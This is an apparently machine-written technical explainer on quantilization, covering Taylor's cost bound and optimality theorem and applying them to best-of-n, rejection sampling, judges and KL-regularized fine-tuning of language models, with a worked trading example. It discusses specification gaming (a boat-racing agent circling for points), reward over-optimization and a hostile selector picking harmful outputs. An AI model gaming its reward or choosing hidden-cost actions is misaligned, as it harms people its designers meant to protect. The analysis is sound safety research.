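# Quantilization Without an Explicit Utility Function: Best-of-n, Rejection Sampling and KL-Regularized Fine-Tuning

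## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

Quantilization is a method for limiting how hard an artificial agent optimizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of actions with probabilities that people have some reason to trust, such as the things a competent human might do. It ranks those actions by how good they look and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

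Taylor's agents have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, but large language models usually don't. Their developers steer them with methods that resemble quantilization, such as generating several answers and keeping the best. Whether Taylor's safety guarantee applies to these methods depends on the assumptions behind it, and the mathematics is short enough to go through in full.

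### Why a maximizer finds the errors

Researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which calculates the average utility of each action's possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest average. This causes problems when the utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Milder cases have already occurred. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, never finishing the race. In another case, simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

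Let U(a) be the utility that the agent computes for an action a, and let V(a) be the value its designers would give that action if they knew everything about it. The difference, c(a) = U(a) − V(a), is the hidden cost, or the harm that the utility function misses. An action can rank highest by U because V is high or because c is high, and maximizing U does not distinguish between the two.

Testing the utility function on ordinary behaviour can miss large errors on rare actions. Suppose the designers know that hidden cost averages no more than k over the actions people normally take, where action a has probability γ(a). That action can still have a hidden cost as high as k/γ(a). This limit rises as the action becomes rarer, and the maximizer's rule does not steer it away from rare actions.

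### The definition

Taylor's remedy leaves the utility function as it is and changes how the agent uses it. Let γ be the base distribution, so that γ(a) is the base probability of action a, and let q be a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Sort the actions by expected utility, best first, and go down the list until the base probabilities add up to q. The q-quantilizer then takes action a with probability P(a), where

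- P(a) = γ(a)/q if a lies above the cutoff;
- P(a) = whatever probability remains, if a is the action at the cutoff;
- P(a) = 0 if a lies below the cutoff.

Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities sum to 1. The middle line is needed only because part of a single action's probability may fall on each side of the cutoff. Actions with equal utility can be put in any order.

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution γ. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under γ. In between, it keeps the relative odds of the actions above the cutoff, so a common good action stays more likely than a rare one that scores slightly better.

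### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a trading program must choose one plan for the day. Its utility function is expected profit in thousands of dollars, and its base distribution is how often experienced human traders choose each plan. One plan is to flood the exchange with sham orders, which could set off a crash. The expected harm to everyone else from this plan is 250 in the same units, but the utility function doesn't include it.

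| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit | Hidden cost | Probability under the 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Flood the exchange with sham orders | 0.01 | 100 | 250 | 0.05 |
| B. Bet on a rumoured merger | 0.04 | 30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C. Sell an overpriced stock short | 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D. Exploit a price gap between exchanges | 0.10 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E. Buy after strong earnings | 0.15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
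| F. Follow the week's trend | 0.20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| G. Buy an index fund | 0.15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| H. Buy government bonds | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I. Act on a newspaper tip | 0.10 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| J. Double a losing position | 0.05 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer picks plan A every time. Plans A to D together hold exactly 20% of the base probability, so the 0.2-quantilizer chooses among those four, and each becomes five times as likely as it was among human traders. Other values of q give other compromises:

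| q | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 50 | −6 |
| 0.01 (here the same as a maximizer) | 100 | 250 | −150 |

The row for q = 0.5 shows how the cutoff rule works. Plans A to E have a combined base probability of 0.35, which doubles to 0.70. Plan F gets the remaining 0.30, less than the 0.40 it would get if its base probability were also doubled.

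Profit and hidden cost both increase down the table, and the best compromise in this example is q = 0.2. A designer who could fill in the last two columns wouldn't need a quantilizer, because they could correct the utility function instead. In practice, the designer has to choose q based on a guess about how much hidden harm the base distribution contains.

### The cost bound

Under this definition, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is immediate for actions above the cutoff. For the action at the cutoff, Carey notes that it and the actions above it together hold at least q of the base probability, so the leftover probability it receives cannot exceed γ(a)/q.

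Call P(a)/γ(a) the probability ratio of an action. If c(a) is never negative, then

expected hidden cost under P = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a)

= (1/q) × expected hidden cost under γ.

Those two lines are the whole proof. In MIRI's examples, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The trading program with q = 0.2 reaches its limit exactly (12.5 is five times 2.5), because all the harm comes from a plan that the quantilizer makes five times as likely. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual harm can be lower. If the same harm had come from plan G instead, the 0.2-quantilizer would have caused none of it.

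No looser rule gives the same protection against every possible hidden cost. Suppose a policy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions, gives one action, a, more than 1/q times its base probability γ(a). If a has a hidden cost of k/γ(a) and every other action has none, the average hidden cost is k under the base distribution and more than k/q under the policy. Carey uses this construction in proving Taylor's results, and adds that a policy's hidden cost has no limit if the policy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

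The same reasoning explains why a quantilizer draws at random. A program that always chose plan B would raise that plan's probability from 0.04 to 1, a factor of 25, compared with at most five for the 0.2-quantilizer. If designers do not know where the harm lies, the program can therefore do more harm than the quantilizer, even though it looks prudent in the table. The problem worsens as the number of actions approaches a continuum, because the base probability of each one approaches zero. Carey points out that any algorithm that settles on a single best action can then suffer unlimited losses, even if it maximizes a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour.

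The cap on the ratio also answers an old objection to modest goals. A satisficer, which accepts any action that clears a threshold, might clear it by building a maximizer and handing over the job. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual under the base distribution, and the cap limits how likely it can become. If one human in a million would delegate to a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This is reassuring only to the extent that the base probability really is that low.

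### The optimality theorem

The 0.2-quantilizer caps the probability ratio at five, but so do plain imitation and a random draw from the worst fifth of the plans. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among all policies that give no action a probability above γ(a)/q.

A policy distributes a total probability of 1 across actions. It can give each action a at most γ(a)/q, and each unit of probability on a adds U(a) to expected utility. The best policy gives the highest-utility action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probability runs out. Any other allocation leaves a better action below its limit while a worse one has some probability, and moving that probability to the better action can never reduce expected utility. With a cap of five, the limits are 0.05 for plan A, 0.20 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.50 for D,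 which add up to exactly 1. The resulting expected profit is 22, the highest any policy can achieve under the same cap.

The cost bound and the theorem combine into a floor on true value. If hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution, then

expected V under P ≥ expected U under P − k/q.

When the designers know only the sign of the hidden cost and this average, no policy has a better worst case than a quantilizer with a well-chosen q. The best q depends on the utilities. If the top actions score barely higher than the average one, moving away from imitation adds risk for almost no gain, so the best choice is q = 1. A q below 1 is worthwhile when the base distribution contains actions that are reasonably common and clearly better than the rest.

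### Which result needs the utility function

The cost bound does not depend on U. Its proof uses only the cap on the probability ratio and the fact that the hidden cost is never negative, so it holds for any ranking. If the trading program's ranking is reversed so that it prefers the least profitable plans, the 0.2-quantilizer chooses plan J with probability 0.25, plan I with 0.50 and plan H with 0.25, and its expected profit is −3.25. The bound still holds for the sham orders, which the program never places, and for any other harm. For example, if the cost is the money lost on plans I and J, human traders lose 0.7 on average and the reversed program loses 3.5, which is five times as much and the most the bound allows.

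Unlike the safety result, the optimality theorem cannot be stated without the utility function U, because it is a claim about expected utility. Taylor's argument therefore separates into a safety result, which requires a cap on the probability ratio, and a usefulness result, which requires a utility function worth maximizing.

Because of this split, the idea also applies when language-model developers have only a learned score, a judge that compares two answers, or a test that an answer passes or fails. If they can cap the factor by which their method raises the probability of any one response, they have a cost bound. Whether the chosen responses are better than unselected ones depends on how well the score, judge or test tracks what people want.

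### What the argument assumes

Hidden cost must never be negative for the guarantee to hold. If some actions have hidden benefits, these can offset the hidden harms in the average under the base distribution, while the quantilizer keeps only the harmful actions. Suppose buying government bonds, plan H, does the rest of the economy a hidden service worth about 16.7. Across human traders this offsets the harm from sham orders, so the average hidden effect is zero. The 0.2-quantilizer never buys bonds, and its expected harm from sham orders is five times that of the human traders, or 12.5, which exceeds the supposed bound of five times zero. MIRI lists situations of this type, where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, among the method's weak points, and Carey shows that for some other kinds of hidden cost imitation or maximizing gives the better guarantee.

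The bound is a multiple of the average hidden cost under the base distribution, so that average must also be small. Plan A makes up 1% of what human traders do, and a 0.01-quantilizer carries it out every time. The guarantee is useful only if q stays well above the base frequency of the worst actions. The choice of base distribution therefore matters a great deal, as MIRI concedes.

The argument covers only one decision. Over a series of decisions the factors can multiply, so ten choices with a cap of five each could make a particular sequence almost ten million times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

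The guarantee holds only for the exact distribution P. A system that learns to act like a quantilizer from examples, as those in Carey's experiments do, has only samples from the base distribution and approximates P, so its performance may fall short of the guarantee.

### Prompts, responses and reward models

For a language model, an action is a piece of text. The model responds to a prompt by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it generates a probability distribution over the next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding method selects one (*TempQuant*, 2026). A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

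*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a language model as a mapping from prompts to distributions over responses. Taylor's construction needs such a distribution as its base. A developer can sample from a language model at will and compute the probability of any given response, whereas human behaviour comes with no list of probabilities. The base distribution also depends on the sampling settings. Changing the temperature spreads out or concentrates the probabilities, which changes the probability ratio of a response.

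The utility function is harder to supply. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which response 1, with score r₁, beats response 2, with score r₂, with probability

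exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The predicted chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% for a response that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change none of these predictions, so a score means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Some reward models, mostly for mathematics and programming, estimate correctness instead of preference.

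Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that optimizing against it tends to lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Like the trading program's profit figure, the reward model is informative about ordinary cases but can be badly wrong about some rare ones.

Three methods use such a score. Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the model and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws responses until one passes a threshold or a check, then returns it. KL-regularized fine-tuning retrains the model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution.

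Best-of-n and rejection sampling in this sense leave the model unchanged and use extra computing time for each answer. According to Lambert, techniques related to best-of-n are common in the "Pro" tiers of chatbots. Lambert, however, uses "rejection sampling" to mean a training procedure in which developers generate many responses, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them.

KL-regularized fine-tuning penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. Researchers also use it to measure how far best-of-n departs from the original model. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a larger n brings a higher reward and a larger divergence. If a quantilizer's cutoff falls cleanly between two actions, every action it can take has the same ratio, 1/q, so the divergence is exactly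 ln(1/q), or about 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at q = 0.2. The cost bound depends on the largest log ratio, which equals the average in this case but can be far above it under other policies.

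## What can stand in for the utility function

The definition of a quantilizer uses the utility function only to rank the actions. The base probabilities and q then determine the result, so any other way of ranking the actions would also work. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, accordingly defines a quantilizer by a base distribution, a quantile and "an ordering over outputs".

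A developer without a utility function usually has something else that can compare responses. It may be a learned score, which rates the text instead of its consequences. It may also be a judge that picks the better of two responses, a pass-or-fail check, or a vote among sampled answers. Some methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses. An observer can also infer a utility function that would explain a system's behavior.

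| Stand-in | Does it give a ranking? |
|---|---|
| Learned score | Yes, among responses to the same prompt, with some ties |
| Pairwise comparison | Only if the preferences contain no cycles |
| Pass/fail check | Yes, but with only two levels |
| Majority vote on final answers | Yes, by how common each answer is |
| The model's own likelihood | Yes |
| Utility inferred from behaviour | Yes, but one exists for almost any behaviour |

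### Quantilizing needs only an order

An increasing transformation of a score keeps higher scores above lower ones, so it leaves a quantilizer unchanged. In the trading example, the designer could replace plan A's expected profit of 100 with 1,000, or replace every profit with the plan's place in the list, and the 0.2-quantilizer would choose each plan with the same probability as before.

Taylor's optimality theorem is about expected utility, but a version of it holds with only a ranking of actions. Suppose the actions at or above some point in the ranking have a combined base probability of t. A policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution can give this group a probability of at most t/q, or 1 if t/q exceeds 1. The q-quantilizer reaches that limit at every point in the ranking, so no policy with the same cap is more likely to choose an action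 at or above any given point. For instance, plans A to C have a combined base probability of 0.10, so a policy with a cap of five can choose one of them at most half the time, and the 0.2-quantilizer does so exactly half the time.

Best-of-n is also unaffected by rescaling because it uses only the ranks of the scores, as *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same is true of the objective that *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) uses to train a model to imitate best-of-n. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training pairs in which the preferred response is the best of n draws and the rejected one is a separate draw from the base distribution. The reward learned from these pairs differs from the original but ranks responses in the same order, so a quantilizer could use either.

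KL-regularized fine-tuning depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce different policies. Training can also be faster with one than with the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce, however well it ranks them. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable parameter, true quality can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a much less accurate one that separates the likely responses more widely. In the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward model could give better results than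 the true reward.

Real scores often contain ties. In the response pools used for *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, only 6–40% of the rewards for a prompt were distinct on average, partly because the software stored them at low numerical precision. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the leftover probability among the actions tied at the cutoff, in proportion to their base probabilities, instead of ordering them arbitrarily. This division also keeps every probability ratio at or below 1/q.

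### Where the size of utilities returns

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, which depends on more than the order of outcomes. Suppose one trading plan earns $10,000 for certain, while another has a 40% chance of earning $30,000 and otherwise earns nothing. If utility equals profit in thousands of dollars, the gamble ranks higher, with an expected utility of 12 against 10 for the safe plan. If utility equals the square root of that profit, the safe plan ranks higher, with about 3.16 against 2.19. Under both utility functions, more profit is better. An increasing transformation therefore preserves the ranking of actions when applied to their expected utilities, but can change it when applied to the utilities of outcomes before averaging.

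Some decision rules do not use averages. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) models a person who judges an action by a quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median or, at the extremes, the worst or best outcome. Caragiannis and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, also compare lotteries by one representative outcome from each. These rules need only an order over outcomes. The gamble above has a median profit of zero, so the safe plan has the higher median utility under any increasing utility function. However, a quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Adding a 1% chance of crashing the exchange to the safe plan would leave its median at $10,000.

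A reward model for text avoids the calculation because it rates the response without listing the possible outcomes. When people compare two pieces of medical advice, their choice already reflects some guess about what would happen to a patient who followed each one, so the score reflects that guess too. But unlike a gap in utility, a gap in scores reflects how reliably people prefer one response, which can be very different from how much is at stake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead predicts the same split of votes whether the responses differ in a misspelt word or a dangerous dose. Averaging such scores over uncertain outcomes is therefore not guaranteed to give a sensible ranking.

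Only the differences between these scores matter, so they indicate which of two responses is better but not whether either is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an outside option to the comparisons and measures scores relative to it, so that a positive score means an acceptable response. A quantilizer working on a single prompt doesn't need this correction, but it matters to a developer who wants one threshold for all prompts.

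### Comparisons that form a cycle

Instead of scoring responses, developers can ask a judge, either a person or another model, which of two responses is better. These comparisons produce a ranking only if they are consistent, and a group of people whose individual preferences are consistent can still produce inconsistent majorities. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C, best first, as A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

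If a developer runs a knockout tournament and decides each match by majority, the winner depends on the bracket:

| First match | Winner | Final | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The response that skips the first match always wins. With equal base probabilities, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 should return the best response, but no response is best, so "top third" has no meaning. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons would hide the problem. Each response wins half of its votes, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for pairs on which people divide two to one.

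One way to recover an order is to ask how often each response beats a random draw from the base distribution, counting a draw of the same response as half a win. Let the base probabilities be 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and let the judge follow the majority. Then

- A beats B, so its win rate is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55;
- B beats C, so its win rate is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35;
- C beats A, so its win rate is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60.

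The order is C, A, B, and a 0.2-quantilizer always returns C. This ranking depends on the base distribution as well as on the judge. C comes first because it beats A, and A is common. If A and C swap base probabilities, B comes first, even though the judge's preference between each pair stays the same.

Another option, from research on learning from comparisons, is the von Neumann winner. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a policy with an expected win rate of at least 50% against any other policy. In this cycle, it chooses each response a third of the time. It doesn't rank the responses or depend on the base distribution. If A had a base probability of 0.01, the von Neumann winner would still choose it a third of the time, making it about 33 times as likely. A knockout tournament among n draws is safer in this respect, because no selector,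 however inconsistent, can make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

### Learning which responses are acceptable

A pass/fail check ranks every passing response above every failing one, with ties within each group. If 30% of the base distribution passes, sampling from the passing responses is the same as running a 0.3-quantilizer. A program can do the checking for some tasks, for example by testing code, but for others a system has to learn from examples which responses are acceptable.

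*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when this is possible. In its setting, an unknown rule labels each response to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable, and the learner knows only a class of rules that contains the true one. For every prompt, the base distribution produces an acceptable response with probability at least g. The learner trains on m prompts, each with k sampled and labeled responses. It must then pick an acceptable response from k fresh samples for a new prompt.

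If (1/g) ln(1/ε) responses are drawn, the probability that none is acceptable is at most ε. For g = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this means drawing 24 responses. The class is learnable if, for any target failure rate, some finite k and m are enough for every true rule and distribution of prompts.

A class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. Given d pairs of responses, each pair belonging to some prompt, there are 2^d ways to label one response in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable. If the class contains a rule for every one of these labelings, knowing which response is acceptable in some pairs gives no information about the other pairs. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. If it exceeds 4mk², then for every learner there is a problem on which it has at least a 2/7 chance of a failure rate of 1/8 or more.

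Learning a rule that labels responses and then using it to choose among the candidates can fail even when the alignment dimension is zero. In one example, responses are numbered from 1 to 2p + 1, and each prompt has a hidden cutoff. Only responses up to the cutoff are acceptable. The base distribution produces only the last acceptable response and the first unacceptable one, each half the time.

The cutoff for a new prompt can't be inferred from the training prompts, so a pass/fail rule learned in advance does about as well as a coin toss. But anyone who can see the candidates can pick the one with the lowest number, which is acceptable if any of them is. This requires an order over the candidates, which pass/fail labels don't provide. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a learned score with more than two values would make the general approach work, though in this example picking the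 highest score would always be correct if scores fell as response numbers rose.

They also rule out a cautious strategy, which accepts a response only if every rule still consistent with the evidence accepts it. This strategy solves the numbered example but fails on another, where each prompt has two possible responses. The first is acceptable and the second may or may not be, except on one unknown prompt, where the roles are reversed. A new prompt could be the exception, so neither response is acceptable under every remaining rule and the strategy returns nothing.

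Their solution is to learn a comparator from pairs in which one response is acceptable and the other is not. For a new prompt, the comparator picks a winner from every pair of candidates, each win earns a point, and the procedure returns a response with the most points. Suppose at least one candidate is acceptable, B are unacceptable, and the comparator picks the acceptable response in every mixed pair. Each acceptable response then beats all B unacceptable ones, so it has at least B points. An unacceptable response can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 points, and the returned response must therefore be acceptable.

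This argument holds even if the comparator's verdicts form cycles among the acceptable responses or among the unacceptable ones. The comparator judges every pair, so there is no bracket to affect the outcome. The number of training prompts required grows roughly as (k²/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)), where d is the alignment dimension and δ is the chance that training goes wrong. The factor k² appears because the proof requires all k(k − 1)/2 comparisons to be right at once.

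A response's points, divided by k − 1, estimate how often it beats a random draw, so the tournament approximates the win-rate ranking from the cycle example. The tournament's guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the true rule is in the class. It guarantees only that responses are acceptable by the standard of those labels, so they may still cause harm that the labels miss.

### Votes and likelihoods as rankings

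For questions with a short final answer, developers can sample many responses and return the most common answer. This ranks responses by the popularity of their answers, which is useful only if popular answers tend to be right. Suppose a model gives 42 in 40% of its responses, 41 in 35%, and other answers in the rest. With a large enough sample, 42 almost always wins the vote. If the developer then returns a random response that ends in 42, the result is in effect a 0.4-quantilizer, because responses ending in 42 become 2.5 times as likely and all others are excluded. With a small sample, 41 sometimes wins, so the match is only approximate.

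A language model's own likelihood can also serve as the score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use "sharpening" to mean any method that shifts a model toward responses that rate highly on a measure of the model's certainty. They tested seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely full response.

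Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sample from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α greater than 1 and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature applies the power to one token at a time, which gives different results. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.44 and leads to a single response, while another has 0.56 and splits evenly between two responses. With α = 2, the word with probability 0.44 comes up about 55% of the time under the power distribution and about 38% under low-temperature sampling. Without any training, Karan and Du's method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some other tasks.

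Part of the explanation seems to be simple selection. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing, and that a variant of best-of-n that repeatedly keeps the most likely partial responses reproduced most of the gains. Training models to match the power distribution more closely gave noisy improvements, limited to certain models and tasks. The power distribution uses a clear ranking, but it is not a quantilizer because its probability ratio keeps rising with the likelihood of the response.

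### A utility inferred from behaviour

If no one has written down a utility function, it is tempting to say that the system has an implicit one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gives this idea a precise form. DPO trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that if P is the best policy for some reward under a KL penalty of weight β, then for each prompt

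r(y) = β ln(P(y)/γ(y)) + a constant,

where y is a response and γ is the base distribution. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels because only differences in reward matter, and training adjusts the model until its own probability ratios fit the human choices.

The formula also works in reverse, for policies that nobody trained on preferences. If a policy P gives some probability to every response the base distribution γ can produce, and to no others, we can define a reward r(y) = β ln(P(y)/γ(y)). The optimal policy for a reward is proportional to γ(y) exp(r(y)/β), which here equals γ(y) × P(y)/γ(y) = P(y), so P is optimal for the reward constructed from it. For example, if three responses have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their implicit rewards at β = 1 are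 −0.92, 0 and 0.92. Almost any policy therefore has an implicit utility in this sense, even one that mostly produces insults.

An implicit reward does rank responses, and researchers can compare that ranking with people's preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and ordinary reward models trained from the same language models, with the same data and training objective. The implicit models were often worse at ranking responses, especially paraphrased or translated ones, because they relied more on the particular tokens in a response. On mathematics and code, which were not in the training data, the implicit models did about as well as the ordinary ones or better.

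A model can also rank responses that it cannot produce. One test used routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but never generated one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied human preferences, the implicit reward of one DPO model chose the right response in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for an ordinary reward model of similar size. The two models were trained differently, so using an implicit reward may not explain the whole gap.

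Being a quantilizer is a much stricter condition than having an implicit reward. A quantilizer's probability ratio can only be 0 or 1/q, apart from one intermediate value at the cutoff. The policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5, so it is not a quantilizer for any q or any ranking. Developers can run the same check on real models using sampled responses. A fine-tuned model will normally fail because its ratio varies from one response to the next. Quantilizers are among the few policies with no finite implicit reward, since the logarithm of a zero ratio is minus infinity.

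A policy that passes the ratio test is a quantilizer for at least the ranking that puts the responses the policy keeps above those it drops. That ranking may be worthless. For example, a policy that samples from a model and keeps only responses beginning with a vowel would pass the test.

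## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the base distribution and returns the one the selector prefers. When the selector ranks by score, best-of-n fails the ratio test for quantilizers because the probability ratio rises gradually with the score. The ratio is still capped, as Taylor's safety result requires, even if the selector has no consistent ranking.

### A cap that holds for any selector

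Let γ(y) be the base probability of a response y, and let P(y) be the probability that best-of-n returns it. Each draw is y with probability γ(y), so the probability that a particular draw is y and the selector also picks it cannot exceed γ(y). Adding over the n draws gives

P(y) = Σ Pr(draw i is y and the selector picks draw i) ≤ n γ(y).

The proof assumes nothing about how the selector chooses, so the selector can be a badly trained reward model, a judge with cyclic preferences, or an adversary looking for the worst response. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies this general setting, where a selection rule picks one of n independent draws and can depend on them in any way. The paper also shows that selectors can achieve most of what the cap allows. If no response is more than M times as likely under some target distribution as under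 the base, a selector that knows these ratios can reproduce the target except with probability e^(−n/M). For a 0.2-quantilizer, M is 5, so 24 draws bring this failure probability below 1%.

The cost bound follows as it did for the quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q, but there is also a shorter proof. If hidden cost is never negative, the returned response's hidden cost is at most the total over all n draws, and the expected total is n times the base distribution's expected hidden cost.

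In the trading example, suppose a hostile selector is given five plans drawn from the human distribution and picks the sham orders (plan A) whenever they appear. It picks plan A with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, just under the cap of 0.05. The expected hidden cost is 12.25, and the bound is 12.5. If a set of responses has total base probability p, a selector that always picks from that set when it can will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to np when np is small, so the bound is nearly exact for rare harms.

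The protection weakens as n grows. If a model gives a dangerous response once in 1,000 draws, a hostile selector with ten draws can return one at most 1% of the time, but with 10,000 draws it almost always can. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) notes that best-of-n may need an n of 10,000 to compete with fine-tuning. At that n, the bound allows expected harm up to 10,000 times that of the base distribution, which is of little use unless the base distribution is extremely safe.

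The proof also requires every draw to come from the base distribution and the selector to return one of them unchanged. A model that reads its earlier attempts before writing another is no longer sampling from the base distribution. A selector that merges two drafts can produce text that the base distribution almost never would. The cap holds even if the draws aren't independent, but the exact formulas below require independence.

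The number of draws can vary between prompts. Raman and colleagues' method makes a few draws for each prompt in a batch, estimates the distribution of its scores, and gives the remaining draws to the prompts where they should raise the score most. The cap for a prompt is then the expected number of draws it receives, because the decision to draw again depends only on earlier draws, and each new draw is still y with probability γ(y). In their example, two prompts share 50 draws and one can receive 40. The average cap across the batch stays at 25, but prompts where good responses are rare get a higher cap. If the base distribution is also more dangerous on those prompts, the total hidden cost can exceed 25 times the base total.

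### The exact distribution

If the selector ranks by a score, it is possible to calculate the whole distribution. Suppose that ties are negligible and that no single response is likely, so that scores are in effect continuous. The percentile of a base response is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ, which is therefore the probability that the best one does. Taking the derivative gives the probability ratio of a response at percentile u:

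P(y)/γ(y) = n u^(n−1).

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use this formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states it as a lemma. For n = 10, the ratio is about 0.02 at the median, 1 at the 77th percentile, 3.9 at the 90th and 9.1 at the 99th. It reaches its maximum of 10 only at the top of the distribution.

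With a finite list of responses and no ties, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability as

P(y) = aⁿ − bⁿ,

where a is the base probability of scoring no higher than y, and b is the base probability of scoring strictly lower. Since γ(y) = a − b, dividing by it gives a ratio of a^(n−1) + a^(n−2)b + … + b^(n−1). This sum has n terms and none exceeds 1, which proves the cap again for this case. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive an equivalent formula as the product of a^(n−1) and a correction factor between 1 and n. The correction is close to n for a good response that the model rarely produces, and equals 1 for the worst response.

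With expected profit as the score, the formula gives the following best-of-5 probabilities for the trading plans. Like best-of-5, the 0.2-quantilizer can make a plan at most five times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

| Plan | Base probability | Best-of-5 | 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sham orders | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| B. Rumoured merger | 0.04 | 0.177 | 0.20 |
| C. Short sale | 0.05 | 0.183 | 0.25 |
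| D. Price gap | 0.10 | 0.263 | 0.50 |
| E. Strong earnings | 0.15 | 0.212 | 0 |
| F. Week's trend | 0.20 | 0.098 | 0 |
| G. Index fund | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0 |
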